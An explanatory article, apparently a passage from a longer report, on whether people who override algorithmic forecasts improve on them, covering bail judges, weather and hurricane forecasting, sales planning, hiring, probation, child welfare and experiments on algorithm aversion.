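At their existing release rates, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5) compared with the tool, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than random release at the same rate.

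Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Its abstract repeats the 90% and 10% figures and still describes most judges' overrides as no better than random. The more detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

The comparison with random release is the least certain of these results, and much less certain than the comparison with the tool. The estimate of nearly 70% has a standard error of 14 points, and it depends on the estimated rate of 14.7% in the full population. If the true rate were one standard error higher, at 15.7%, the judges as a group would do about as well as random release.

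The estimate relied mostly on extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether none or all of the detained defendants are assumed to have misbehaved if released.

The study also provides better evidence about the group than about any one judge, because most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. But the differences between judges weren't just luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose earlier record predicted a ΔM one point higher had, on average, a ΔM 0.69 points higher in the later half (standard error 0.27).

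### What separated good judges from poor ones

The study called judges low-skill if the probability that they did worse than the tool was at least 0.9, and high-skill otherwise. A judge with an 80% chance of being worse than the tool would therefore count as high-skill. As a group, however, the high-skill judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the tool, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5 points.

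High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from those facts alone, and the two sets of predicted decisions would have led to nearly the same misconduct rates. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones and the low-skill judges' were worse, so the difference between the groups probably came from how they used information that the tool lacked.

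Low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial staff that did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the low-skill judges put more weight on race, while the high-skill judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

Low-skill judges also became stricter after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts (standard error 2.2), while high-skill judges showed no such change. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the drop reaching about 12 points in the second shift after the hearing.

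Judges' backgrounds explained little about who was in the high-skill group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics, including experience, party and override rate. Eight independent tests at the 5% level have a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive, so a court shouldn't choose its judges on this basis.

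### Testing the assumptions

The results hold only if the straight line gives the right answer at 100% and judges are trying to minimise misconduct. Angelova and colleagues varied both assumptions, as well as the algorithm.

| Version of the analysis | Judges doing worse than the algorithm (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% (6.1) |
| Extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge, with bounds beyond | at least 87% (7.7) |
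| Weighting each kind of misconduct by its social cost | 91% (6.1) |
| Separate groups by race, age, education or charge | at least 74% (6.4) |
| Replacing the city's tool with a machine-learning model | 95% (6.0) |

The second row is the most reassuring because it hardly depends on extending the line beyond the data. At most cut-offs, at least one judge released nearly everyone, so little had to be guessed.

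Trading accuracy for equal treatment doesn't explain the low-skill judges' poor results either. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the tool in release rates for defendants with the same misconduct potential, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

The judges' aims are harder to determine. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed detention recommendations more often just before an election, which suggests that they consider more than misconduct.

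The study's definition of release also depends on people other than the judge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the judge sets bail and the defendant then pays it or doesn't. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who couldn't pay as detained. A judge who wanted a safe defendant released might overestimate what he could afford, and so appear to have chosen to detain him. Low-skill judges used money bail more often, and did particularly badly when they used it. Some of what looks like poor prediction of misconduct may therefore be misjudgment of what defendants can pay, although the harm to the defendant is the same.

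### Contraction

An older method avoids extrapolation. Lakkaraju and colleagues call it contraction, and Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). It works like this:

1. Find a lenient judge. Suppose she releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them commit misconduct.
2. Rank the 90 by the algorithm's risk score and remove the riskiest until the number matches a stricter judge's. To get down to 80, remove ten. Suppose six of those had committed misconduct.
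3. Compare the remainder with the stricter judge's record. The algorithm's 80 include 12 cases of misconduct. If the stricter judge released 80 of 100 similar defendants and 14 committed misconduct, the algorithm did better.

Every outcome in this comparison is observed, because the lenient judge released everyone involved. The method assumes that the two judges received similar defendants, as random assignment would ensure. It can test an algorithm only at release rates below the lenient judge's.

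Contraction also helps the algorithm. The lenient judge has already detained ten people, and if she did so because of something only she could see, the algorithm benefits from her judgement. The judge and the algorithm together chose the 80 people it "released". This matters little when the lenient judge releases 98% of defendants, but the effect grows as she detains more people and matters a great deal if she releases only 70%.

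Contraction and extrapolation both lack direct evidence about a kind of case that every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling such gaps with the experts' own decisions when their consistency seems to come from expertise. This may help train a model, but it is circular for scoring overrides because it would count the experts as right wherever they agreed.

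### Randomising who sees the recommendation

A court that can run an experiment needs fewer assumptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release without payment. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The interim data cover 943 cases without the recommendation and 948 with it.

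The comparison works even though nobody knows how many defendants faced unnecessary bail. Suppose that, without the tool, the judge releases 75 of 100 defendants, of whom 60 behave and 15 don't. With the tool, the judge releases 70 of another 100, of whom 58 behave and 12 don't. Wrongful releases fall by three. Because defendants were randomly assigned, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. Two fewer of them went free in the second group, so about two more must have faced unnecessary bail. The tool therefore reduced total errors by about one per hundred defendants.

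Besides random assignment, the method requires that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. A judge who tells a defendant "the computer thinks you'll run" could change the defendant's behaviour directly. The recommendation in one case also mustn't affect the next case. A judge might learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply it when the recommendation is hidden, which would make the two groups look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) criticises most earlier work for treating a judge's tendency to follow the algorithm as a fixed trait, when the design of a trial may change that tendency.

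In Dane County, seeing the tool's recommendation made the judge agree with it more often, by 5.6 points, but did not significantly change accuracy. This result doesn't establish whether the judge was right to override the tool, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the tool acting alone. No group in the trial had the tool decide, so they could only calculate bounds, but these were narrow enough to show that the tool alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

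This study and the mid-Atlantic study measured different things, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues scored the recommendations as issued, so the tool's extra strictness counted against it, mostly because it recommended unnecessary bail. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness by matching release rates. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse recommendations if its cut-off for recommending bail is too low. The courts, tools and judges also differed, so the cut-off may not be the whole explanation.

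### Reversing a random sample of overrides

The most direct way to find out what overrides prevented is to reverse some of them at random. When the loan officer refuses someone the system would approve, the bank could make one in ten of those loans anyway. She would have to record her forecast before the bank randomly selects which refusals to reverse. The staff who manage the loan shouldn't know she objected, or they might watch that borrower more closely and change the outcome.

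Suppose she refuses 400 such applicants, the bank lends to a random 40, and ten default. The estimated default rate for all 400 is 25%, with a standard error of about 7 points. If the system forecast 0.20 and she forecast 0.40, the break-even rate is 30%, which is within one standard error of the estimate, so the sample is too small to show which forecast was more accurate. If the true rate is 25%, the bank would need to make about 300 of these loans for the 5-point gap from break-even to equal two standard errors, and about 75 of them would default.

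The bank can learn more for the same money by choosing which outcomes to reveal. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which deals with claims about extreme risks, ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost. For the paired Brier difference, revealing one outcome narrows the possible range of D by 2|h − f|. At equal cost, revealing the outcome of an override from 0.20 to 0.60 therefore narrows the range twice as much as revealing that of one from 0.20 to 0.40. For overrides of the same size, small loans are better choices than large ones because their outcomes cost less to reveal. The bank can select the more informative outcomes per unit of cost with higher probability, as long as every override has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the analyst weights each result by the inverse of that chance.

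In lending, the harm from a reversed refusal is mostly financial. A hospital can't use a lottery to withhold treatment from a patient whose doctor believes he is in danger, and few courts would release a defendant by lottery. Hospitals and courts might accept a lottery for borderline cases, but the results would then apply only to those cases. Reversal is easier to defend when the system's choice is the more cautious one, such as an extra blood test for a patient whom the doctor would have sent home.

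### Replaying a software agent's run

When the system is software, an analyst can sometimes observe what happens both with and without the same override. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this with language-model agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. The agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. Another model supervised each run and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. It wasn't told whether the run would fail.

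To score an intervention, the program restores the shop to its exact state before that step, takes the replacement action, and lets the original agent finish the task. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the replacement and once out of five with its own action, the intervention's score is 60 percentage points.

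The second set of runs, which Canale and Soulis call a paired placebo, matters because an agent that gets another try may succeed without help. They also included runs that were going to succeed, so a supervisor that interfered with good work lost points for any damage, plus a fixed 5 points for each interruption.

Replay can also distinguish the ability to explain a failure from the ability to prevent one. In another test, models saw a complete failed run, knew that it had failed, and chose one action to change. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at this but was the weakest of the five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. If people are similar, an operator's convincing explanation of a failure is poor evidence that her overrides would have prevented it.

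The method works only if the analyst can restore everything that affects the outcome. The simulated shop always responds to the same action in the same way, and the program checks that each replay reproduces every earlier observation exactly. A real shop couldn't be reset like this, because its customers would remember the first refund. Canale and Soulis also kept only 103 of 143 candidate runs, dropping those whose outcome varied too much when the agent repeated its own action. Their scores therefore leave out many cases that could have gone either way, where it is hardest to know whether to override.

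## Whether overrides improve accuracy in practice

Weather services have the cleanest records of people overruling a model, because everyone learns whether it rained and the forecast doesn't change the rain. In other fields, the operator's decision can hide or change the outcome. A shop's sales don't show the demand for items it didn't stock, an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a probation officer may prevent the crime she predicts. A poor score is therefore stronger evidence against a weather forecaster than against an operator in these other fields.

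### Rain

Decades ago, the US National Weather Service used a measure close to the paired Brier difference. Its forecasters see a probability of rain from Model Output Statistics (MOS), a set of equations that turns a weather model's output into local forecasts, and then publish their own. As Leftwich explains in *Using Skill Scores to Assist Assessment of the "Man-MOS-Met Mix"*, the service measured the percentage by which forecasters improved on the Brier score of MOS. It paid particular attention to cases where the two probabilities differed by at least 20 points. For those cases, the percentage improvement is the mean D with its sign reversed, divided by the Brier score of MOS.

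In day-ahead forecasts for the central United States between October 1999 and September 2000, forecasters improved on MOS most from July to September and least from January to March. In the January to March quarter, their forecasts were less accurate than the MOS forecasts from the midnight model run but more accurate than those from the noon run.

One of these overrides came on 11 February 2000, when MOS gave a 20% chance of rain or snow that night near Pleasant Hill, Missouri. The local forecaster saw that snow was running a few hours behind one model's timing and published 70%. The change would reduce the squared error by 0.55 if anything fell and increase it by 0.45 if nothing did. Leftwich doesn't report whether anything fell. He proposed reviewing many such cases, along with the forecasters' written reasoning, to learn which kinds of reasoning work.

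An earlier trial shows how much can depend on the direction of a change. Sangster and Manker (1986), in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, tabulated every combination of MOS probability and human probability for 30 weather stations on 62 days. Sangster made the human forecasts himself. These are four of the combinations:

| MOS | Sangster | Forecasts | Share with rain | Break-even share | Total squared error saved |
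|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 29 | 20.7% | 5% | −0.91 |
| 10% | 30% | 140 | 20.7% | 20% | +0.40 |
| 30% | 10% | 35 | 14.3% | 20% | +0.80 |
| 30% | 50% | 38 | 52.6% | 40% | +1.92 |

In the first two rows, MOS gave the same forecast and rain was equally common, but Sangster lost accuracy by lowering the forecast and gained slightly by raising it. Nine forecasts in one part of the region account for the whole loss in the first row. It rained in five of those nine cases, and a single storm could have caused several of the five.

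Sangster's overrides improved accuracy overall, but he had seen the output of a newer weather model than the one behind MOS, so some of the improvement came from that model.

### Better models leave less to correct

Whether people improve on a forecast depends heavily on which forecast they start from. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) compared a national team of forecasters with several automated systems. They scored heavy-rain forecasts by the threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of the event divided by the total number of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. For an inch or more of rain in the coming day, the team's score was 20% to 40% better than those of two American models over two decades, and 5% to 15% better than the European model's between 2008 and 2012.

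The team did not beat an automated product that combined many models and corrected their usual errors. In 2012 the two had statistically similar scores for forecasting an inch of rain, even though the automated forecast came out about an hour before the team's deadline. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected average of many runs of the European model did significantly better than the team.

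Much of the forecasters' earlier advantage may therefore have come from correcting the models' recurring errors. Those corrections are useful, but software can make them too. A firm whose dispatchers beat a crude model should check whether they also beat the same model after a simple correction.

Later comparisons favoured the automated forecasts more clearly. Mass (2018) compared the Weather Service's official forecasts with its National Blend of Models, which combines many models and corrects them statistically. He concluded that forecasters, on average, could not beat the best automated systems. Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka also found, in *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations*, that the blend generally did better, but they scored both against the same estimate of actual conditions that the service uses to tune the blend, which gives the blend an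 advantage.

The National Weather Service (2017) describes the blend as guidance for the forecasters who prepare the official forecasts. Forecasters who start from the blend and score worse than it does would have done better, on average, to leave it unchanged. These comparisons cover all forecasts, though, so they could obscure a minority of very good changes.

### Hurricanes and AI weather models

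AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. In an interview with the National Weather Service, Wallace Hogsett of the National Hurricane Center said the center's forecasters began using these models as guidance during the 2025 season. The official forecasts are still human judgements.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues scored the 2025 forecasts in *Forecast Verification Report* (2026). They compared people and models on identical sets of forecasts, using only model output that forecasters could have had in time. Track error is the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions.

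The centre's 240 Atlantic forecasts were more accurate than nearly all the models and the usual ways of combining them, but the average forecast from Google DeepMind's model was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the centre issued 298 forecasts and set accuracy records at every range from 24 to 120 hours, though DeepMind's model was still more accurate from 48 to 120 hours. The model became available only after the season had begun, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

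According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's model kept its lead in the 2026 season up to 6 September, with a lower average track error than the official forecast and all other public models. These figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific.

People did better at forecasting a storm's strength. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and roughly matched DeepMind's at other ranges. Forecasters were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. That comparison covers 2023 to 2025, so most of it predates DeepMind's model.

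A model's accuracy at one task is a poor guide to its accuracy at another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European centre's AI model also had lower track errors than the official forecast in 2025, but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity. A forecaster would have been right to follow it on track and overrule it on intensity.

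The hurricane centre aims for consistent forecasts as well as accurate ones, because people plan evacuations around them and a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to use. Between 2023 and 2025 its official Atlantic track forecasts changed less from one issue to the next than those of several leading models. A forecaster may sometimes keep to an earlier track for the sake of consistency, even if that makes the forecast slightly less accurate.

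### World events

Forecasts of elections, exchange rates and conflicts share the main advantage of weather forecasts, because the outcome is usually public and the forecaster rarely affects it. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied a forecasting tournament that ran for eight months. Some participants saw a machine forecast alongside historical data, and others saw only the data. The researchers used the second group to estimate what the first would have believed without the machine, and then fitted

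final forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast

On average, forecasters gave their own belief a weight (α) of 0.86. Someone whose own forecast was 0.60 and who saw a machine forecast of 0.20 would move to about 0.54. Only the best forecasters relied on the machine when they could expect it to do well. The others tended to favour machine forecasts that agreed with what they already thought.

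Those machines extrapolated from past data, and it was sometimes sensible to rely mainly on one's own view. Language models can also read the news, so they are much harder to outperform. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, which continually compares the forecasts of people and language models. Superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), while the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so that gap is out of date.

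*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone.

This last result suggests that people and AI still had different information in 2025, but it doesn't show that a person who edits an AI forecast will improve it. A statistical combination can weight each side by its accuracy, whereas most tournament participants put nearly all the weight on their own forecasts. If people treat language models the same way, they will lose most of what the model could add.

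Edits probably have the best chance of improving accuracy close to the event, when news arrives quickly. Yang and colleagues found that several language models were more accurate than the market price well in advance but less accurate near the end. For the newest AI models, the hurricane record is the closest thing to a direct test. Forecasters who could see the AI forecast still had larger track errors than the AI. The test is imperfect because they were weighing many models rather than editing one.

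### Sales

Companies that plan their stock often begin with a statistical forecast of demand, which planners then adjust for promotions, price changes and other events. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies.

The effect on accuracy varied widely with the size and direction of the adjustment. Larger adjustments tended to help, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it, and upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of optimism.

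Percentage error and limited stock can both exaggerate the difference in accuracy between raising and lowering a forecast. Percentage error, which many companies use, is larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low by the same amount. Forecasting 100 units and selling 50 is a 100% error, while forecasting 50 and selling 100 is only a 50% error. Stock matters because sales can't exceed it. If a planner cuts a forecast from 100 to 60 and the shop orders 60, it will sell at most 60, and the cut will look accurate even if customers wanted 100. The choice of error measure can't explain why planners so often raised forecasts that were already above eventual sales, but missing stock might explain a few of those cases.

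Business forecasters call this kind of check "forecast value added". It measures the change in error that each step of the process produces. Suppose repeating last month's sales gives an average error of 30%, the statistical forecast 24%, and the planner's final version 26%. The statistical forecast has added six percentage points of value, and the planner's changes have removed two.

This is the mean D with the sign reversed and a different error measure, except that companies often average it over all products, including those whose forecasts the planner did not change.

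Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured how overrides affect profit in an experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could overrule a tool that recommended which products to stock. They reported in 2020 that the overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% on average. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on established ones, likely because a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

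A retailer that looked only at the average would take away the merchants' discretion over all products, including those where it was making money.

### Hiring

A hiring record has no outcome for anyone the manager turned down. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, dealt with this by comparing managers with one another. They studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

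After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the firms had paid for several weeks of training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant in the same pool went without a job. A pool is everyone whom one manager was considering for one location in a given month. The measure is

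exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] / the largest number possible

Here Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. Suppose four green, three yellow and three red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of three greens, and the red applicant ahead of three greens and two yellows, for a total of eight exceptions. The most exceptions possible is 21, which would happen if the manager hired all three reds ahead of the seven other applicants. The manager's exception rate is 8/21, or 38%.

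After the test was introduced, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. The average exception rate was 22%, and managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, a one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with stays about 6% shorter, or roughly six days for the median worker.

Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Their data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had declined an offer would appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen.

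Some applicants whom managers passed over one month were hired at the same place later, so how long they stayed can be compared with how long the people hired ahead of them stayed. Greens who waited stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows who waited stayed about 12% longer. The difference between greens who waited and yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

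Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, as measured by output per hour for 62,427 workers at six firms. They therefore had no evidence that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

The evidence that frequent exceptions did harm is therefore fairly strong. The case against exceptions in general is weaker, because a manager who makes only a few may choose them well. The study also covers simple jobs, for which managers may learn less from an interview than they would when hiring a surgeon or a head teacher.

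### Probation and parole

Probation officers learn whether the people they supervise are arrested again, whichever way they decided. But their decisions can affect whether that happens.

In the US federal system, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment sorts people under supervision into risk levels, which officers may change. Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined records for 259,571 people. Nearly all the overrides raised the risk level, and many moved people convicted of sex offences into the highest categories. The levels predicted reoffending less well after the overrides than before.

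Some of these overrides may reflect how harmful a new offence would be rather than how likely the officer thinks it is. An officer may put a sex offender under close supervision because a new offence would do terrible harm, even if she agrees with the tool that one is unlikely.

Closer supervision may also work. A study of parole in Georgia shows how much this could matter. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, looked at parolees whose risk scores put them near the boundary between two levels of supervision:

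| Officer's decision | Parolees | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

The stricter overrides look like mistakes when scored as forecasts, because fewer of the people officers singled out for more supervision were arrested. Assamidanov and Powell conclude instead that the extra supervision prevented crime. The table alone can't establish this, because the parolees under stricter supervision had fewer past drug arrests, for example, and may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. Assamidanov and Powell also report that parolees got their officers at random, which is stronger support because it allows a comparison between similar people who happened to get stricter or more lenient officers.

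Lighter supervision had no significant effect on arrests, so these overrides may have saved officers' time with little harm. The study is a working paper, and one of its two authors works for the department that supervises the parolees.

If closer supervision prevented some crimes, that could explain part of the federal result. But closer supervision can also reveal offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would make the overrides look more accurate than they were. The federal figures are good evidence that officers' changes made the tool's risk levels less predictive, but we can't infer much from them about whether the changes made anyone safer.

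### Child welfare

When someone calls a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screener decides whether to investigate, using a score that estimates the child's risk to help. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores, which gave them a rare chance to see how people respond to a model's mistakes.

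"A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020) reports that child welfare hotline screeners were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. The screeners didn't know the system was faulty, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, which apparently gave them enough information to doubt the score.

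This study measures success against the corrected score, not what later happened to the child. It therefore shows that screeners can catch a malfunction, which is a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't show whether they improve on a model that is working properly.

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills later ran a randomised trial in which only some child-protection workers could see an algorithm's score. Children whose cases went to those workers had fewer hospital stays for injuries. But like the bail trial in Dane County, this trial tests the benefit of giving people the tool, not whether their overrides improve on it.

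### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

The clearest advantage a person can have is newer information. The preliminary temperature forecasts that Novak and colleagues studied were 7% to 9% more accurate than MOS forecasts from eight hours earlier, but only 4% to 5% more accurate than the next MOS forecasts, which came out four hours after the forecasters' own. So nearly half of the advantage disappeared once the model had newer data. The rest can't have come from timing, since the forecasters had published first.

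Forecasters' private information also eventually reaches the models. For example, measurements from aircraft flying into a hurricane help forecasters judge the storm at once, and then go into the next run of the models.

Large changes did better than small ones in both the weather and sales records. When the national weather team changed a MOS temperature forecast by more than 8°F, the change was usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. The team's small changes, which were far more common, reduced the error by about 5%. People probably make large changes only when they have a strong reason, and may make small ones mostly because they want to contribute something. These results therefore don't show that planners would do better by doubling their usual adjustments.

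The direction of overrides is harder to interpret. When nearly all overrides go the same way, as in federal probation, either the model is biased the opposite way or the operators want something besides accuracy. The model's signed error can help distinguish these explanations, provided the decision didn't change the outcome. If sales match the model's forecasts on average and planners still raise most of the forecasts, the bias probably comes from the planners or their incentives.

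Operators also need to learn how their overrides turned out. A weather forecaster knows by the next day, while the hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance to notice a mistake. The weather team's advantage over the European model nearly doubled in the five years after the team began scoring itself against that model. Novak and colleagues credit a policy of starting from the best available forecast and changing it only when confidence is high, and they recommend faster scoring and more training. Their record can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the scoring, or from the forecasters' growing experience with the European model over the same years.

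## Algorithm aversion: rejecting forecasts that are better

Scoring itself against the European model may have helped the national weather team, but seeing a model perform can also put people off using it, even when the results show that the model beats them.

Rejecting a system's forecasts counts as algorithm aversion only if the system is more accurate than the person on the rejected cases. A dispatcher who overrides half of the model's forecasts isn't averse if her overrides improve them. Some researchers define aversion as an attitude. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), for example, defines it as a tendency, conscious or not, to resist relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform people. The definition here covers only choices because an override log doesn't record attitudes.

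A choice leaves the motive open. If the operator dislikes algorithms as such, she would have accepted the same forecast from a person. Other explanations are possible:

- Justified distrust: she has good evidence that the system is unreliable in this kind of case.
- Overconfidence: she overrates her own forecast and would set aside a colleague's just as readily.
- Wanting control: she is willing to use the system's forecast as long as she can change it.

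Overconfidence and a wish for control can reduce accuracy as much as a dislike of algorithms does, but the remedies differ. Experimenters have tried to separate these three causes by changing the source of the advice and by letting people adjust it.

### Seeing the model err

In the first of the five 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played the part of admissions officers. They forecast how well real MBA students had done relative to their classmates, using details such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same data.

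The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw how the model did on 15 students, another made 15 forecasts and saw their own results, a third saw both sets of results, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

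People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. Seeing their own mistakes didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on their own forecasts, although those mistakes were larger on average than the model's.

The other studies varied the pay, replaced the forecasts about students with a ranking of US states by number of airline passengers, or had people choose between the model and another participant. Across all five, 741 people saw both sets of results, and the model was more accurate for 610 of them (83%). They were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first airline study, the effect among people who had seen the model do better could have been chance (p = 0.11), but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036 people (p = 0.002).

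Participants in the first study also estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles. Their average answers can be compared with the true rates, which follow from what each set of forecasts would have earned:

| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

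Seeing the model's errors brought people's estimates closer to the truth, so losing some confidence in it was reasonable. People who had seen both the model's results and their own still rated the model slightly higher on this measure, yet most of them made the mistake of betting on themselves.

These participants had some excuse, because 15 forecasts are weak evidence. The model's average advantage was 3.5 percentiles, with a standard deviation of 6.1 across participants, and about a third of those who saw both sets of results did not see the model do better. The excuse is much weaker in the airline studies, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's and about nine in ten participants saw the model do better.

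People's overconfidence in their own forecasts explains part of the result. When the researchers paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual outcome, people became more confident in themselves, though not in the model, and chose the model less often. But seeing the model err also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecasts, which overconfidence in their own can't explain.

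Participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That could be a sensible reason to prefer a person who is currently less accurate, but it didn't apply here because the ten paid forecasts came without feedback.

### Being allowed to change the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the wish for control in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up published in 2018. In its first study, 288 people forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. The researchers told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and then offered different terms for using it:

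| Terms | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 32% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts could be changed, by any amount | 73% |
| Every forecast could be changed, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

More than half of the people who would have refused a fixed model were willing to use an adjustable one. Participants made limited use of their freedom to adjust it. Those who could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those allowed ten changes used them all. In a later study, the size of the permitted change made no difference to how many people chose the model, which suggests that they valued having some say more than making large corrections.

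The groups that could make changes also forecast more accurately than the group that couldn't, but the changes weren't necessarily improvements. Most people in the group with the fixed model had rejected it and relied on their own, much worse forecasts.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task to separate the two effects. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between a model's estimates and another person's. The researchers picked human estimates within 2 percentiles of the model's and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could change it.

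Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Those who could make changes altered 63% of the estimates, and this reduced accuracy. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make changes (p = 0.04).

Participants were also less likely to change the worst estimates. They changed 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others, and made smaller changes to them. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an "emergency brake". That describes the outcome fairly, but participants had only the data the model had used, so they may have had no way to spot the worst errors. An operator with information the model lacks might do better.

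The two experiments are consistent once their baselines are clear. Suppose people who reject the model have an average error of 22 percentiles, and take the other errors from the Zurich experiment and the acceptance rates from the 2018 study. If 32% accept a fixed model, the average error is 0.32 × 17.4 + 0.68 × 22 = 20.5. If 76% accept an adjustable one, it is 0.76 × 18.0 + 0.24 × 22 = 19.0. In this example, letting people adjust the forecasts reduces the overall error because more people accept the model, even though the adjustments themselves add error.

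This argument works only where people are free to ignore the model. In a firm that uses the model's forecast unless a dispatcher intervenes, the model is already in use, so harmful changes bring no offsetting benefit. Such a firm could still limit the size of changes. The 2018 paper found that limited adjustment led to better long-term accuracy than unlimited adjustment, although a limit would also prevent a dispatcher who knows that a bridge has closed from making a large correction.

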